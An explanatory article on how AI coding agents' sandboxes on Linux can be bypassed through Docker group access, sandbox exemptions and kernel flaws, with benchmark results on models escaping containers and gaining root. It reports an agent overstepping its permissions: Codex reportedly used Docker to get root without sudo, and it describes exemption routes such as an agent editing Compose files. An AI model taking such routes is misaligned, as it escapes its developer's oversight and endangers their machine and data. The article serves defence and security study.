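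Some older advice for general Linux users favors setuid bubblewrap, and it is still easy to find. In an October 2025 Arch Linux forum thread, *Recent Glycin sandboxing vs. unprivileged user namespaces*, flooklab (2025) asked whether setuid bubblewrap or user namespaces were safer. An experienced member preferred setuid, mainly because turning on user namespaces opens them to every program on the machine. That view was defensible at the time, but it came six months before CVE-2026-41163 and the decision to end setuid mode. Linux From Scratch, a guide to building a Linux system by hand, notes that people now generally consider setuid bubblewrap a bad idea.

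A developer who follows the older advice with version 0.12.0 will get an error message and no sandbox. The advice is more dangerous on a distribution with an older version, where bubblewrap may accept the setuid bit and appear to work normally. An agent that searches the web for help with a broken sandbox could find and suggest the same advice, so a developer should be wary of any fix that makes bubblewrap setuid.

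## Can access to Docker undo a ban on sudo?

Access to Docker can undo a ban on sudo if Docker is set up in the standard way on Linux. In that setup, the Docker daemon runs as root, and a user who can send it requests can do almost anything root can, even if no sudo rule mentions that user. The no_new_privs flag doesn't prevent this, because the daemon already runs as root. In 2025, researchers found that a security tool's option to remove sudo from build jobs still let the jobs become root through Docker.

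### Why control of the daemon amounts to root

The daemon receives requests through a Unix socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to communicate. Root owns the socket, but members of a group called docker can also use it. Installing Docker creates this group on some Linux distributions but doesn't add users to it. Developers often join the group because they would otherwise have to use sudo for every Docker command. Docker warns that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user".

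This follows from an ordinary Docker feature that lets whoever starts a container share a host folder with it. Containers often need files from the host, such as source code to test. According to Docker, the shared folder can be the top of the host's file system, and the container can then change anything in it. The daemon sets this up with root's rights, even if the user who asked couldn't have opened the files directly. Docker's developers document this problem, whereas Tymshare's operators hadn't foreseen a similar one with their compiler.

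A sudo rule can allow a single program and forbid all arguments, but membership of the docker group can't be that specific, because Linux checks only whether a process may use Docker's socket. An administrator therefore can't use the group to let an agent start only one particular test database. Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon*, a rule from an older checklist for auditing servers, warns that group membership alone is enough to gain elevated privileges.

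Granting this access for a short time is also difficult. Docker describes a method where the developer stays out of the group and types a group password to open a single terminal with access to the daemon. An agent running elsewhere on the desktop then has no access by default. But Docker cautions that this is not a security boundary against malicious code running as the same user, which could tamper with scripts or settings that the developer later uses in the privileged terminal. Background programs started from that terminal also keep their access after the developer closes it.

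### The gap in Harden-Runner

StepSecurity's Harden-Runner monitors and restricts build jobs on GitHub's runners, where jobs can normally use sudo without a password. *Evolving Harden-Runner's disable-sudo Policy for Improved Runner Security* (Sharma, 2025) reports that more than 6,000 open-source projects had adopted the tool's community version by April 2025. Harden-Runner's disable-sudo option removed the job's user from the sudoers file so that a compromised build tool couldn't become root.

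However, the user still belonged to the docker group. NVD's *CVE-2025-32955 Detail* (2025) says that a job could use the Docker daemon to start a privileged container, which has all of root's capabilities, or to reach the host's files. The job could then regain root access or restore the sudo rights that Harden-Runner had removed. The flaw affects Harden-Runner versions from 0.12.0 up to, but not including, 2.12.0. NVD lists it under "privilege chaining", a category for rights that become dangerous in combination.

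OSV's *GHSA-mxr3-8whj-j74r* (2025), a copy of the official advisory, rates the severity at 6.0 out of 10. The attacker must already be able to run code on the runner, for example through a compromised dependency. A coding agent working in the job would already meet this condition. The score also assumes that the attack exposes no confidential data, which seems too optimistic. StepSecurity itself warns in a later guide, *Triaging Privileged Container*, that an attacker in a privileged container can read the host's memory and any secrets stored there.

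Version 2.12.0 introduced a replacement option, disable-sudo-and-containers. It blocks sudo as before, removes access to the sockets of Docker and containerd (a lower-level service that runs containers), and uninstalls Docker.

The advisory lists 2.12.0 as the fixed version, but upgrading without switching to the new option is probably not enough. Sharma recommends the new option as the full fix, and StepSecurity planned to retire the old one because, according to the advisory, it "does not sufficiently restrict privilege escalation on its own". A job that kept the old option after upgrading would get alerts about attempts to evade it, but its user would apparently still have access to Docker.

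Sharma recommends the new option only for jobs that don't use containers. Other jobs may need Docker and even privileged containers, for instance to build container images inside a container or to test kernel modules. StepSecurity can alert a job's owners whenever a privileged container starts, or end the job automatically. But it acknowledges that these alerts are harmless more often than its other alerts about suspicious processes, since many jobs start privileged containers on purpose.

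### Why agents get the same access

Developers want agents to do much of what build jobs do. To fix a bug in a web application, an agent may need to build the application's container, start a database next to it and run tests against both. If the developer belongs to the docker group, so does the agent, and keeping the sudo password from it makes little difference. In 2026, thunderbong shared a report of Codex using Docker this way in *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*, and commenters disagreed about whether developers could be expected to know the risk.

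A sandbox can block the agent from reaching the Docker daemon, but then the agent can't use Docker. Anthropic says Docker is "incompatible with the sandbox" in Claude Code and suggests exempting the Docker commands a developer needs. On a Linux machine where the developer belongs to the docker group, an exempted command can act as root through the daemon.

Anthropic warns that a broad exemption for Docker covers everything Docker can do. Its own example exempts only Docker Compose, which starts a set of containers described in a file. Even this is risky because the file is usually in the project folder, where Claude can edit it and then run Compose on it outside the sandbox. A sudo rule has the same weakness if it permits a script that reads its instructions from a file the agent can change.

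Claude Code applies exemptions strictly. If a command line combines an exempted Docker command with one that isn't exempt, the whole line stays in the sandbox. So does a build script that calls Docker internally. These checks make it less likely that an unrelated command leaves the sandbox, but they don't limit what an exempted command can do through the Docker daemon.

Exempted commands still go through Claude Code's permission system, but exempted Docker commands run without a prompt if the developer has also written a rule that allows them. A project's settings file can also add exemptions, unless the sandbox is in a stricter state that Anthropic calls admin-required, so developers should check that file before they start an agent in a stranger's repository.

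Keeping Docker commands in the sandbox but letting them use the daemon's socket is hardly safer, because the daemon does the work outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that allowing the Docker socket "effectively grants access to the host system". On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional filter to block Unix sockets, so anyone relying on the sandbox to keep an agent away from Docker should check that the filter is installed. OpenAI lists the Codex setting that opens all Unix sockets under "dangerous settings".

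Cursor for macOS had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-73218, before version 3.0.0. It affected Macs with both Docker Desktop and a command-line tool for development containers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail*, an agent in Cursor's sandbox could start a privileged container and use it to read and change the user's home folder. The agent could also run commands on the Mac with the user's rights, without another permission prompt. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) gives the severity as 7.7.

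This sandbox escape didn't give the agent root on the Mac, because Docker Desktop runs its daemon in a Linux virtual machine, and root there isn't automatically root on the Mac. On a Linux machine where the Docker daemon runs as root, as it ordinarily does, an agent that could start a privileged container would effectively have root on the host.

### Bugs in Docker Desktop

The docker group has root-level power by design, so no update will remove it. CVE-2025-9074, by contrast, was a bug in Docker Desktop. A container should be able to reach the Docker daemon only if someone has given it access, for example by sharing the socket. In versions from 4.25 up to, but not including, 4.44.3, Linux containers could reach the daemon over Docker's internal network without being given access.

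A malicious container could then create new containers and control existing ones. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9074 (GCVE-0-2025-9074)* (2025), which reproduces Docker's record of the flaw, lists its severity as 9.3. In some set-ups, including Docker Desktop on Windows with Microsoft's Linux environment, the container could also open the host's drive with the rights of the user running Docker Desktop. Enhanced Container Isolation, a protection Docker sells to businesses, didn't prevent this.

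Docker fixed the flaw on 20 August 2025. In an assessment six days later, CISA noted that code demonstrating the flaw had been published, but recorded no attacks. Before the update, a developer who ran an agent in a container without sharing the Docker socket could still have been exposed. The update would not have protected a developer who had deliberately shared the socket with the agent's container.

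Docker had already warned about a similar danger in its general documentation. If administrators make the daemon reachable over a network, containers on the same machine can still connect to it even if a firewall keeps other machines out. Docker notes that this can easily lead to privilege escalation.

Enhanced Container Isolation can also restrict which Docker commands a container may send through a shared socket. This is closer to a narrow sudo rule than group membership is, but it still depends on the software enforcing the restrictions correctly. Docker Desktop 4.46.0 did not enforce them (CVE-2025-10657), and Docker fixed the flaw in 4.47.0 on 25 September 2025.

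### Rootless containers

Docker can also run without root. In rootless mode, the daemon and its containers run inside a user namespace that belongs to an ordinary user. The older option maps a container's root to an ordinary user ID but leaves the daemon itself running as root, according to Docker's *Rootless mode*.

Rootless mode still needs two privileged helper programs, newuidmap and newgidmap, which have the setuid bit or equivalent capabilities. They let a user's namespace use extra user and group IDs that the administrator has reserved for that user, normally at least 65,536 of each. Once the helpers and reserved IDs are in place, an ordinary user can install and run the daemon. The helpers do a much narrower job than a root daemon that accepts requests for any kind of container, but a flaw in one of them could still allow privilege escalation.

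According to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*, root in a rootless container corresponds to the user who runs Docker. An agent that controls the daemon therefore gains no rights over the host beyond that user's. But if the user is the developer, those rights include access to private keys, saved passwords and every other project on the laptop. Rootless mode removes the easy way to become root on the host, but an agent can still use Docker to get past a sandbox meant to hide the developer's files.

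Rootless mode also lacks some of Docker's functions. Docker's *Troubleshooting* lists the main limitations, and some workarounds restore part of the privilege that rootless mode removed.

| Function | In rootless mode | Way around the limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed | Generally slower, because an ordinary program handles traffic instead of the kernel | Share the host's network with the container, or use an experimental driver with a privileged helper |
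| Ports below 1024 | Unavailable by default | Use a higher port, give Docker's rootless helper a capability, or relax the rule for the whole machine |
| Limits on memory and processor time | Docker ignores its usual options unless the host has systemd and version 2 of Linux's resource controls | Configure the host to use both |
| AppArmor protection for containers | Unsupported | None listed |
| Networks that span several machines, and saving a running container's state | Unsupported | None listed |
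| Storage | Fewer storage drivers, and no main data folder on an NFS network drive | Use a supported driver and a local disk |

Most of these limitations should matter little to an agent that starts a test database or a small web server on a laptop. Losing resource limits could cause more trouble, since an agent might start a test that uses up the machine's memory while the developer believes a limit is in force. Until version 29.5 of Docker's engine, a rootless container also couldn't properly share the host's network, and the host couldn't reach a container at the address Docker reported for it.

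Rootless mode also depends on user namespaces, so it doesn't work where administrators block them. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict them, but Docker's rootless package works there because the system already includes a security profile for it. Developers who install rootless mode with Docker's script have to add a profile themselves, which requires administrator rights.

Installing rootless Docker doesn't turn off a root daemon that is already on the machine. Docker suggests disabling the old daemon and its socket first, although the two daemons can run side by side. If the old daemon keeps running and the developer stays in the docker group, an agent can send its requests to the old daemon instead.

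## Does a sandbox without privileged helpers remove the risk?

Without a privileged helper, a bug in the sandbox program can no longer give an attacker root, but a bug in the Linux kernel still can. Bubblewrap without setuid and rootless Docker both need user namespaces, which make kernel bugs easier to reach by letting ordinary users call kernel code that only root could call before. Kernel developers have argued for years about whether removing privileged helpers is worth exposing more of the kernel, and both sides found new evidence in the kernel flaws of 2026.

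### The case against user namespaces

A process that is root inside a user namespace still shares the kernel with the rest of the machine. For example, if a user sets up a firewall in a private network namespace, the kernel processes its rules with the same packet-filter code it uses for the machine's own firewall. A memory error in that code may let the user take control of the kernel and become root on the whole machine.

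*Thoughts on tightening up user namespace creation*, by the kernel developer Andy Lutomirski (2016), reports that Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Arch had user namespaces turned off at the time, and that Ubuntu required CAP_SYS_ADMIN to create one. Lutomirski worried that users might confuse other parts of the system or exhaust its resources, but he singled out the exposed kernel code as a problem that developers would probably never fully solve. He suggested letting administrators list the users who may create namespaces.

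Debian kept the feature off by default on kernels older than 5.10, for the same reason. A later request to restore that default, *Bug#1012547* (2022), lists six recent kernel problems that the old default would have blocked.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, largely agreed. In *LSM patches for v6.1*, Torvalds (2022) wrote that user namespaces had been "a big new attack surface" and that he personally thought they were a mistake. He didn't propose removing them, since too much software already relied on them. Instead of a simple on/off switch, he wanted a control that would let trusted system programs create namespaces while blocking "random things" from doing so.

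In *Landlock: Namespace and capability control*, Salaün (2026) lists several such flaws from 2022 to 2026, including errors in the packet filter and in the code for mounting file systems, and describes them as exploitable only with capabilities gained through a user namespace. Some of the 2026 advisories recommended turning off user namespaces for ordinary users until a fix arrived.

### The case for them

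Eric Biederman, who wrote the user namespace code, objected to the change Torvalds was defending, which let security modules (kernel components that add their own permission checks) block the creation of a user namespace. Biederman (2022), in *Introduce security_create_user_ns()*, argues that people create user namespaces to build a container, to sandbox an application such as Chrome, or to attack the machine. He argues that blocking creation would make containers and sandboxed applications less secure or stop them from working. It would also leave an attacker's program running and free to try something else, when he thinks the kernel should kill it.

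He predicted that developers who couldn't rely on user namespaces would go back to setuid programs, "creating a less secure system overall". Another developer in the discussion sympathised, and expected some distributions to require root for every container again and then give root to everyone who needed a container. Torvalds accepted the change anyway.

McVittie (2024), in *Re: Linux: Disabling network namespaces*, describes Debian's old namespace switch as a trade-off between attacks on the kernel and attacks on ordinary programs. Bubblewrap and Chromium's sandbox had to be setuid root when namespaces were off. Turning namespaces on removed that need but made everyone rely on a larger part of the kernel being secure. Bubblewrap has since dropped its setuid mode, so it now works only with namespaces on.

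The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In 2024 Biederman accepted that user namespaces "undoubtedly" enlarge the attack surface for ordinary users, though he thought the seriousness was debatable. He also believed that distributions had stopped carrying their own patches to disable the feature. John Johansen, who works on AppArmor, replied that almost all of them still had such a patch but left it inactive. The exchange appears in *Re: capabilities: user namespace capabilities* (Johansen, 2024).

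A list of kernel flaws is good evidence that user namespaces expose more code, but it can't show how many attacks a browser's or an agent's sandbox has stopped, because nobody assigns CVE numbers to stopped attacks. iximiuz Labs, a training site for container technology, gives a fair account of when user namespaces help. If a process escapes a container because of a careless setting or a bug in the container software, a user namespace usually leaves it with an unprivileged account on the host. If the bug is in the kernel, the user namespace doesn't help and may have made the bug reachable.

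The distribution has already settled much of this for a developer choosing a sandbox. If all programs on the machine can already create user namespaces, installing bubblewrap exposes no additional kernel code, so using it is clearly better than running the agent unconfined. The developer faces a real choice only where the distribution restricts user namespaces.

### Ubuntu's restriction

Ubuntu has come closest to what Torvalds asked for. It uses AppArmor, a security module that can restrict a program to a list of permitted actions, called a profile. The profile applies no matter who runs the program, in addition to the usual checks on the user's ID.

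Ubuntu's developers already had a patch that could disable user namespaces completely, but it broke desktop environments, Flatpak and container software, so it was useful only in an emergency. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes the replacement as a way to allow user namespaces for programs with a legitimate use for them. Ubuntu first offered the restriction as an option in version 23.10, while its developers collected reports of software it broke.

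According to Ubuntu, any program can create a user namespace in version 24.04, but a program without a suitable profile gets no extra permissions inside it. This lets more programs keep running under the restriction. It doesn't help bubblewrap, which needs those permissions to mount the sandbox's file tree.

Ubuntu's restriction on unprivileged user namespaces depends on the kernel supporting the right kind of profile. The plan for turning it on, *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, included a start-up check that would switch it off on kernels without that support. The Ubuntu version alone may not show whether the restriction is on, so a developer should check the setting itself.

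Researchers at Qualys found three ways around the restriction. Some programs, including the Nautilus file manager and a small shell called BusyBox, came with broad profiles that other software could exploit. Ubuntu doesn't classify these as vulnerabilities, because someone who gets past the restriction gains only what most other distributions allow by default. That is reasonable, but it means the restriction is a weak barrier against a program that can run arbitrary commands, as a coding agent can outside its sandbox. It works better against a confined program, or one whose flaw doesn't let an attacker start a shell.

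Ubuntu recommended tighter settings and narrower profiles, and planned to make improvements the default in later releases. Other software can undo these protections without the developer noticing. For example, LXD, a container manager, disables the restriction while it runs.

### Two ways to make bubblewrap work

On Ubuntu, a system restriction may stop the Claude Code or Codex sandbox from starting. Developers can fix this by loading a profile that exempts bubblewrap or by switching the restriction off for the whole machine. Either change needs administrator rights only once.

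OpenAI recommends the profile. Ubuntu 25.04 includes it, so installing bubblewrap should be enough. On Ubuntu 24.04, an administrator may have to copy it from a package of extra profiles and load it. OpenAI gives the machine-wide switch as a fallback if the profile is unavailable or doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic tells users to check whether the restriction is on and, if so, to add a profile for bubblewrap.

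Anthropic adds that its profile applies only to bubblewrap, not to the commands that run in the sandbox. This matters because bubblewrap is designed to start other programs. If those programs inherited its exemption, anything on the machine could get around the restriction by starting bubblewrap first, much as software could with BusyBox. Ubuntu also warns that Flatpak and other software use bubblewrap, so a mistake in the profile can affect them. It recommends that only administrators who know AppArmor well add one by hand.

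| Setting on Ubuntu | Bubblewrap | Commands that bubblewrap starts | Every other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on, no profile for bubblewrap | Cannot build its sandbox | None | No capabilities in a user namespace, unless the program has its own profile |
| Restriction on, with the narrow profile | Works | No exemption | Unchanged, though any program can start bubblewrap |
| Restriction off | Works | Can gain capabilities in a new user namespace, unless the sandbox prevents it | Can gain capabilities in a user namespace |

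Switching the restriction off lets the agent's sandbox work, but it also lifts the restriction for everything else on the machine. A package's installation script, a compromised browser, another person's account and any command the agent runs outside its sandbox can then all reach the extra kernel code. The machine is no less protected than an ordinary Debian 13 system, but it has lost a protection that its owner probably didn't know about. The command in OpenAI's instructions changes only the running system, so the restriction normally returns after a restart. When the sandbox breaks again, a developer may be tempted to make the change permanent.

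A kernel flaw from June 2026, called pedit COW (CVE-2026-46331), shows the risk of leaving user namespaces open. It is in a module that rewrites network packets, and a local user could exploit it to become root. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) describes Debian 13 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 as vulnerable with their default settings, which leave user namespaces open. On Ubuntu 24.04, an attacker had to go through a program whose profile still permitted namespaces. Ubuntu 26.04 had the same kernel flaw but blocked that route by default.

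Stanescu (2026) announced temporary measures on 1 July in *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, before Ubuntu had a corrected kernel ready. Users of older releases could disable the faulty module if they didn't need it. On Ubuntu 26.04, the restriction already blocked the attack, so a developer who had switched it off for an agent would probably have made the attack possible again.

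### CrackArmor

Three months earlier, in March 2026, Qualys published nine flaws in AppArmor itself, under the name CrackArmor. The code had been vulnerable since Linux 4.11, released in 2017. *CrackArmor*, by Saeed Abbasi, reports that Qualys counted more than 12.6 million business systems with AppArmor on by default. This is an estimate of how many systems the flaws could affect, not how many were attacked.

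The central flaw was a confused deputy. An ordinary user isn't allowed to change AppArmor's profiles, but could get a privileged program to load, replace or remove them. Qualys used su, a standard setuid tool for switching accounts, as the privileged program.

An attacker who controlled the profiles could remove one that protected a system service, or load a very strict one to stop administrators from logging in remotely. The attacker could also load a profile that granted full use of user namespaces, which cancelled Ubuntu's restriction on them. The other flaws, mostly errors in how the kernel read and stored profiles, could crash the machine, reveal parts of the kernel's memory or, in some combinations, give the attacker root.

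Qualys demonstrated one route to root that used memory errors in the kernel, and another that combined a changed AppArmor profile with an error in how sudo sends email. Abbasi argues that CrackArmor was a failure of AppArmor's code and doesn't discredit the idea of attaching limits to programs. This is right, but a security module has to interpret complicated rules inside the kernel, so an error in it can be as serious as any other kernel error.

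Whether an agent could have used the flaws depended on how it ran. Luci Stanescu (2026) explains in *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* that on a machine without containers, an attacker needed help from a privileged program and could use su only with access to an account's password. An agent running as the developer doesn't normally know the developer's password, so it would have had difficulty using su. Inside a bubblewrap sandbox, no_new_privs would also have prevented su from gaining root privileges.

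Containers were more exposed in one respect, because an attacker who controlled the container's image could exploit the kernel flaws without su. In theory this could have led to an escape from the container, though nobody had demonstrated one when Stanescu wrote. A team that ran its agent in a container to avoid privileged programs on the host could therefore still have depended on the faulty kernel code.

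The complete fix was a kernel update with eleven patches for the nine flaws, and each patch later received its own CVE number. Every supported Ubuntu release had the central flaw, but versions 14.04 and 16.04 lacked the combination that led to root access. Ubuntu also hardened su on versions 20.04 to 25.10 and fixed sudo on 22.04, 24.04 and 25.10. Those updates made attacks on ordinary hosts harder, but only the kernel update protected machines that ran untrusted containers.

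Ubuntu normally installs security updates within a day, but a new kernel takes effect only after a restart. A laptop whose owner put it to sleep every night for a month, without restarting it, would have kept running the vulnerable kernel.

The University of Toronto's *Vulnerability advisory CrackArmor* (2026) lists Red Hat's family of distributions as unaffected because they use SELinux, a different security module. It points to corrected packages for Debian but found no direct statement from SUSE, only reports of a patch. It also suggests disabling user namespaces for ordinary users where feasible. On a developer's machine, disabling them would stop bubblewrap from working and could leave an agent with no sandbox.

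Another flaw in this layer followed CrackArmor. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-47331* describes a timing error in AppArmor code that Ubuntu had added to its kernels. The error affected Ubuntu 24.04, 25.10 and 26.04, and could in theory let an ordinary user run code in the kernel. Its severity score is 7.8 out of 10.

### Copy Fail

Some kernel flaws don't involve user namespaces. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let any local user become root without a namespace, sudo rule or setuid sandbox launcher. The flaw was in algif_aead, a module that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption functions.

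The kernel's security team received the report on 23 March 2026, and developers fixed the main Linux code on 1 April. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* reports that the flaw became public on 29 April and that a working exploit was available within a day. Most distributions released since 2017 had the flaw. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* calls it "the worst Linux vulnerability in years", partly because the same exploit worked unchanged on nearly all of them.

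Ubuntu 24.04 was vulnerable despite its namespace restriction. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) lists every release before 26.04 as affected, apart from some older kernels. Ubuntu disabled the module as an emergency measure on the day of disclosure and then released fixed kernels, such as 6.8.0-117.117 for 24.04. As with CrackArmor, users had to restart to get the fix.

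Many sandboxes also filter system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The default filter that Kubernetes applies under its strictest standard policy didn't block the call that Copy Fail used. A custom filter could have blocked it, but someone would have had to write that filter before knowing that this module was faulty.

A coding agent's sandbox has the same weakness. It can hide the developer's private keys and block the internet while still letting a command use the kernel's encryption functions. If a project's test suite had contained an exploit, the agent could have run it inside the sandbox, and the protection would have failed in the kernel. Stanescu warned that the flaw might also allow an escape from a container, although no public exploit did that at the time.

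Dirty Frag, disclosed a week later, is harder to classify. It is a pair of flaws, one in modules for encrypted network traffic and the other in a module for a distributed file system. Salaün lists both as exploitable only through user namespaces. However, Stanescu (2026), in *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, reports that the published exploit worked on Ubuntu hosts and that version 26.04 also needed the fix. Either the exploit got past the restriction on namespaces, or Salaün was wrong that both flaws depend on them.

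| Flaw made public in 2026 | Part of the kernel | Affected Ubuntu releases | Did limiting user namespaces help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrackArmor (March) | AppArmor | All those supported at the time, to different degrees | Not reliably, since attackers could cancel Ubuntu's restriction |
| Copy Fail (April) | Encryption module | Before 26.04, except some older kernels | No |
| Dirty Frag (May) | Two network modules | 18.04 to 26.04 | Sources conflict |
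| pedit COW (June) | Packet-editing module | 18.04 to 25.10; the error is also in 26.04 | Yes, on 26.04 |

An administrator who limits user namespaces reduces the number of kernel flaws that an agent can reach, but can't reduce it to zero because every process on the machine shares the kernel. A virtual machine avoids this sharing by giving the agent its own kernel.

### Landlock

Landlock is a Linux security module that lets an ordinary program restrict itself. The program gives the kernel a list of the files and network ports it still needs, and the kernel blocks any other access of the kinds the list covers. Child processes inherit these limits and can add more but can't remove any. The aim is to reduce the harm from bugs and from unexpected or malicious behaviour, according to Landlock's Linux kernel documentation (Salaün, 2026).

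Landlock needs no setuid helper because a program can use it only to give up rights, not to gain them. It also needs no user namespace because it checks access to existing files instead of building a new file tree. An agent's launcher could limit its own writes to the project folder and then start the command, which would inherit the limit.

Landlock works without a privileged helper, but it covers less. Its network rules refer to port numbers, so unlike Claude Code's proxy, they can't allow one website and block another that uses the same port. Landlock also can't permit some mounts and forbid others. Once a program restricts any kind of file access, the kernel stops it from changing how filesystems are mounted, which gets in the way of container software.

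As of May 2026, Landlock couldn't stop a process from creating a user namespace or using the capabilities it gained there, so a command limited to one project folder could still reach the kernel code at the centre of the dispute. Other tools handled this poorly. System call filters, for example, can't read all the options of the newer call for creating processes, so container software has to block that call completely.

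On 20 October, developers added a change to the kernel's code that closes this gap (Noack and Salaün, 2026). It lets a program list the types of namespace and the capabilities that it and its children may use. A process that creates a user namespace still appears to have every capability there, but the kernel refuses any attempt to use one that isn't on the list. This gives individual programs, without an administrator's help, the kind of control that Ubuntu provides for the whole machine. The change requires version 12 of Landlock's interface, which most installed systems probably won't have for some time.

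Landlock would have done little to stop Copy Fail. An attacker reached the faulty module by opening an encryption socket, one type of the channels that programs normally use for communication. Landlock had no general control over which types of socket a program may open, and developers were still reviewing a proposal to add one in May. Even with that control, Landlock would have blocked the attack only if its rules already forbade encryption sockets.

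Landlock is also kernel code and has its own errors. On the same day in October, Günther Noack fixed a memory error that had existed since Landlock first supported file restrictions. He judged that an attacker could achieve very little with it, because the worst result was waking the wrong waiting tasks, and in practice there were none to wake.

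## Could a capable agent find such a route?

Leading models now almost always succeed when told to become root on a misconfigured Linux machine, and an attempt costs less than a dollar. There is much less evidence about what agents do when nobody has mentioned root, for instance when a missing permission stops them from finishing a bug fix.

Some routes only require the agent to notice a known misconfiguration, such as a broad sudo rule or membership in the docker group. Others require it to turn a published advisory or patch into a working attack, or to discover an unreported flaw. Whether an agent would do any of this unprompted depends on how it behaves as well as on what it can do.

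| What the agent does | What the evidence shows | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and uses a known misconfiguration | The best models succeed nearly every time | Strong: repeated tests with automatic scoring |
| Applies a published flaw | The best models often succeed, sometimes even against the kernel | Strong for the ability, thinner for machines with normal protections on |
| Discovers a new flaw | Models have found new routes to root, mostly with experts directing them | Good that it happens, poor on how often and at what cost |
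| Does any of these unprompted | It has probably happened | Weak: incidents in hacking exercises and users' own accounts |

### Known misconfigurations

*LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) introduced a Linux privilege escalation benchmark of 12 machines, each with one planted weakness. The model starts with an ordinary account and has to become root. According to *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026), three of the cases involve setuid programs or sudo rules, one involves the docker group, and the other eight involve passwords, leaked information or scheduled jobs. The setuid, sudo and docker cases make up a third of the benchmark and involve the kinds of access that sandboxing tools and containers can leave within an agent's reach.

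The early scores are now out of date. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved between 33% and 83% of the cases, depending on how much guidance it had. A professional penetration tester, someone paid to test systems by breaking into them, solved about 75%.

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 12 cases. It gained root access in all 120 runs within 20 rounds, where a round is one reply from the model plus the commands it asks for. Each success cost about 18 cents. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 99.2% of runs for about half a cent each.

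The benchmark has been public for years, so these models may have seen solutions during training. Normann and colleagues ruled this out for a small model of their own by training it on generated practice machines that excluded the benchmark's passwords, file paths and vulnerable programs. After the training, it succeeded in 93.3% of runs, up from 40.8%. The training cost about $121, and the model runs on a single consumer graphics card. An agent can therefore score highly without memorised answers or a leading laboratory's model.

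All of the small model's failures were on the docker group case, a type that the researchers had deliberately left out of its training. It noticed the Docker access in every failed run, but it usually became root only inside a container and got no further. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model with no special training, solved this case every time, so the necessary knowledge of Docker isn't rare.

Containers have similar weak points. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The model starts inside a container, usually as root, and has to read a file on the host. The researchers tell it to escape but not which weakness they planted. The easier tasks include containers with excessive privileges and containers that can reach the Docker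 daemon. The researchers expected each of these to take a security professional less than half an hour. The large models of late 2025 already did well on them, and many attempts cost about $1.

Every task in both benchmarks contains a weakness to find. A real laptop may have none, and the benchmarks can't show how many laptops have one. However, during the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four ways out that its designers hadn't intended, two of them through default login credentials. Given that people building a test of isolation left four openings by mistake, it would be surprising if ordinary developers left none.

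### Published flaws

Exploiting a published flaw usually takes more work, because the agent has to understand the error and build an attack that runs on a particular system. At SandboxEscapeBench's middle difficulty level, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs. Neither solved any task at the two hardest levels. Across all 18 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded half the time. Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time, though Marchand and colleagues give its score as 49% in one place and 56% in another.

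Telling the models which weakness to look for made both much faster on a small budget, which suggests that working out what was wrong had been the main obstacle. On larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. An attacker who uses injected text to name a flaw could therefore save some agents much of the work.

The scores then rose quickly. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release generally, solved every SandboxEscapeBench task at least once in five attempts. It had a far larger budget than earlier models in their main tests, so the comparison isn't exact. In all 14 failed runs, the model's own attack had broken the sandbox, which stopped responding. On a developer's laptop, a crash like that would end the attempt, and the developer would probably notice.

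The Linux kernel is a harder target. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) includes 193 known kernel flaws, along with many in browsers and other software. For each flaw, an agent received a description and an input that triggered the error, then had two hours to gain rights that its sandbox was supposed to deny it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 of the kernel flaws and Mythos Preview on 12, while no other model succeeded on more than one. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average over the whole benchmark, roughly 200 times the cost of running Opus 4.7 on each misconfigured machine.

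Those results came from runs with two standard protections turned off, one that places the kernel at a random address in memory and one that restricts user namespaces. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with both protections on, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 8 and Mythos Preview on 3. This gives some support for restrictions like Ubuntu's, but the totals don't show how much each protection contributed.

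*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier stage of the same work. Agents had to build one component of a kernel exploit, such as the ability to overwrite a chosen piece of memory, but didn't have to reach root. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 performed best. Given a description of each flaw and its patch, it built 14 of 25 Linux components. With example code as a starting point, it built 23. Eight of the 20 Linux flaws were in the packet-filter code that critics of user namespaces worry about.

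On Windows, the same combination completed 1 of 20 tasks without example code and 8 with it. Jang and colleagues warn against using this result to compare the operating systems, because the tools and the type of task also differed. The gain from example code is more informative, because such code often appears soon after a flaw becomes public, as it did within a day for Copy Fail, and an agent with internet access can look it up.

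An agent trying to get root on a real machine can pick whichever flaw looks easiest to exploit, and models do better this way than when they are assigned one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that Mythos Preview went through 100 Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025, selected 40 that seemed usable, and built working privilege-escalation exploits for more than half of them. Such an exploit only works on a machine without the relevant update, but a laptop that is rarely restarted could easily lack it.

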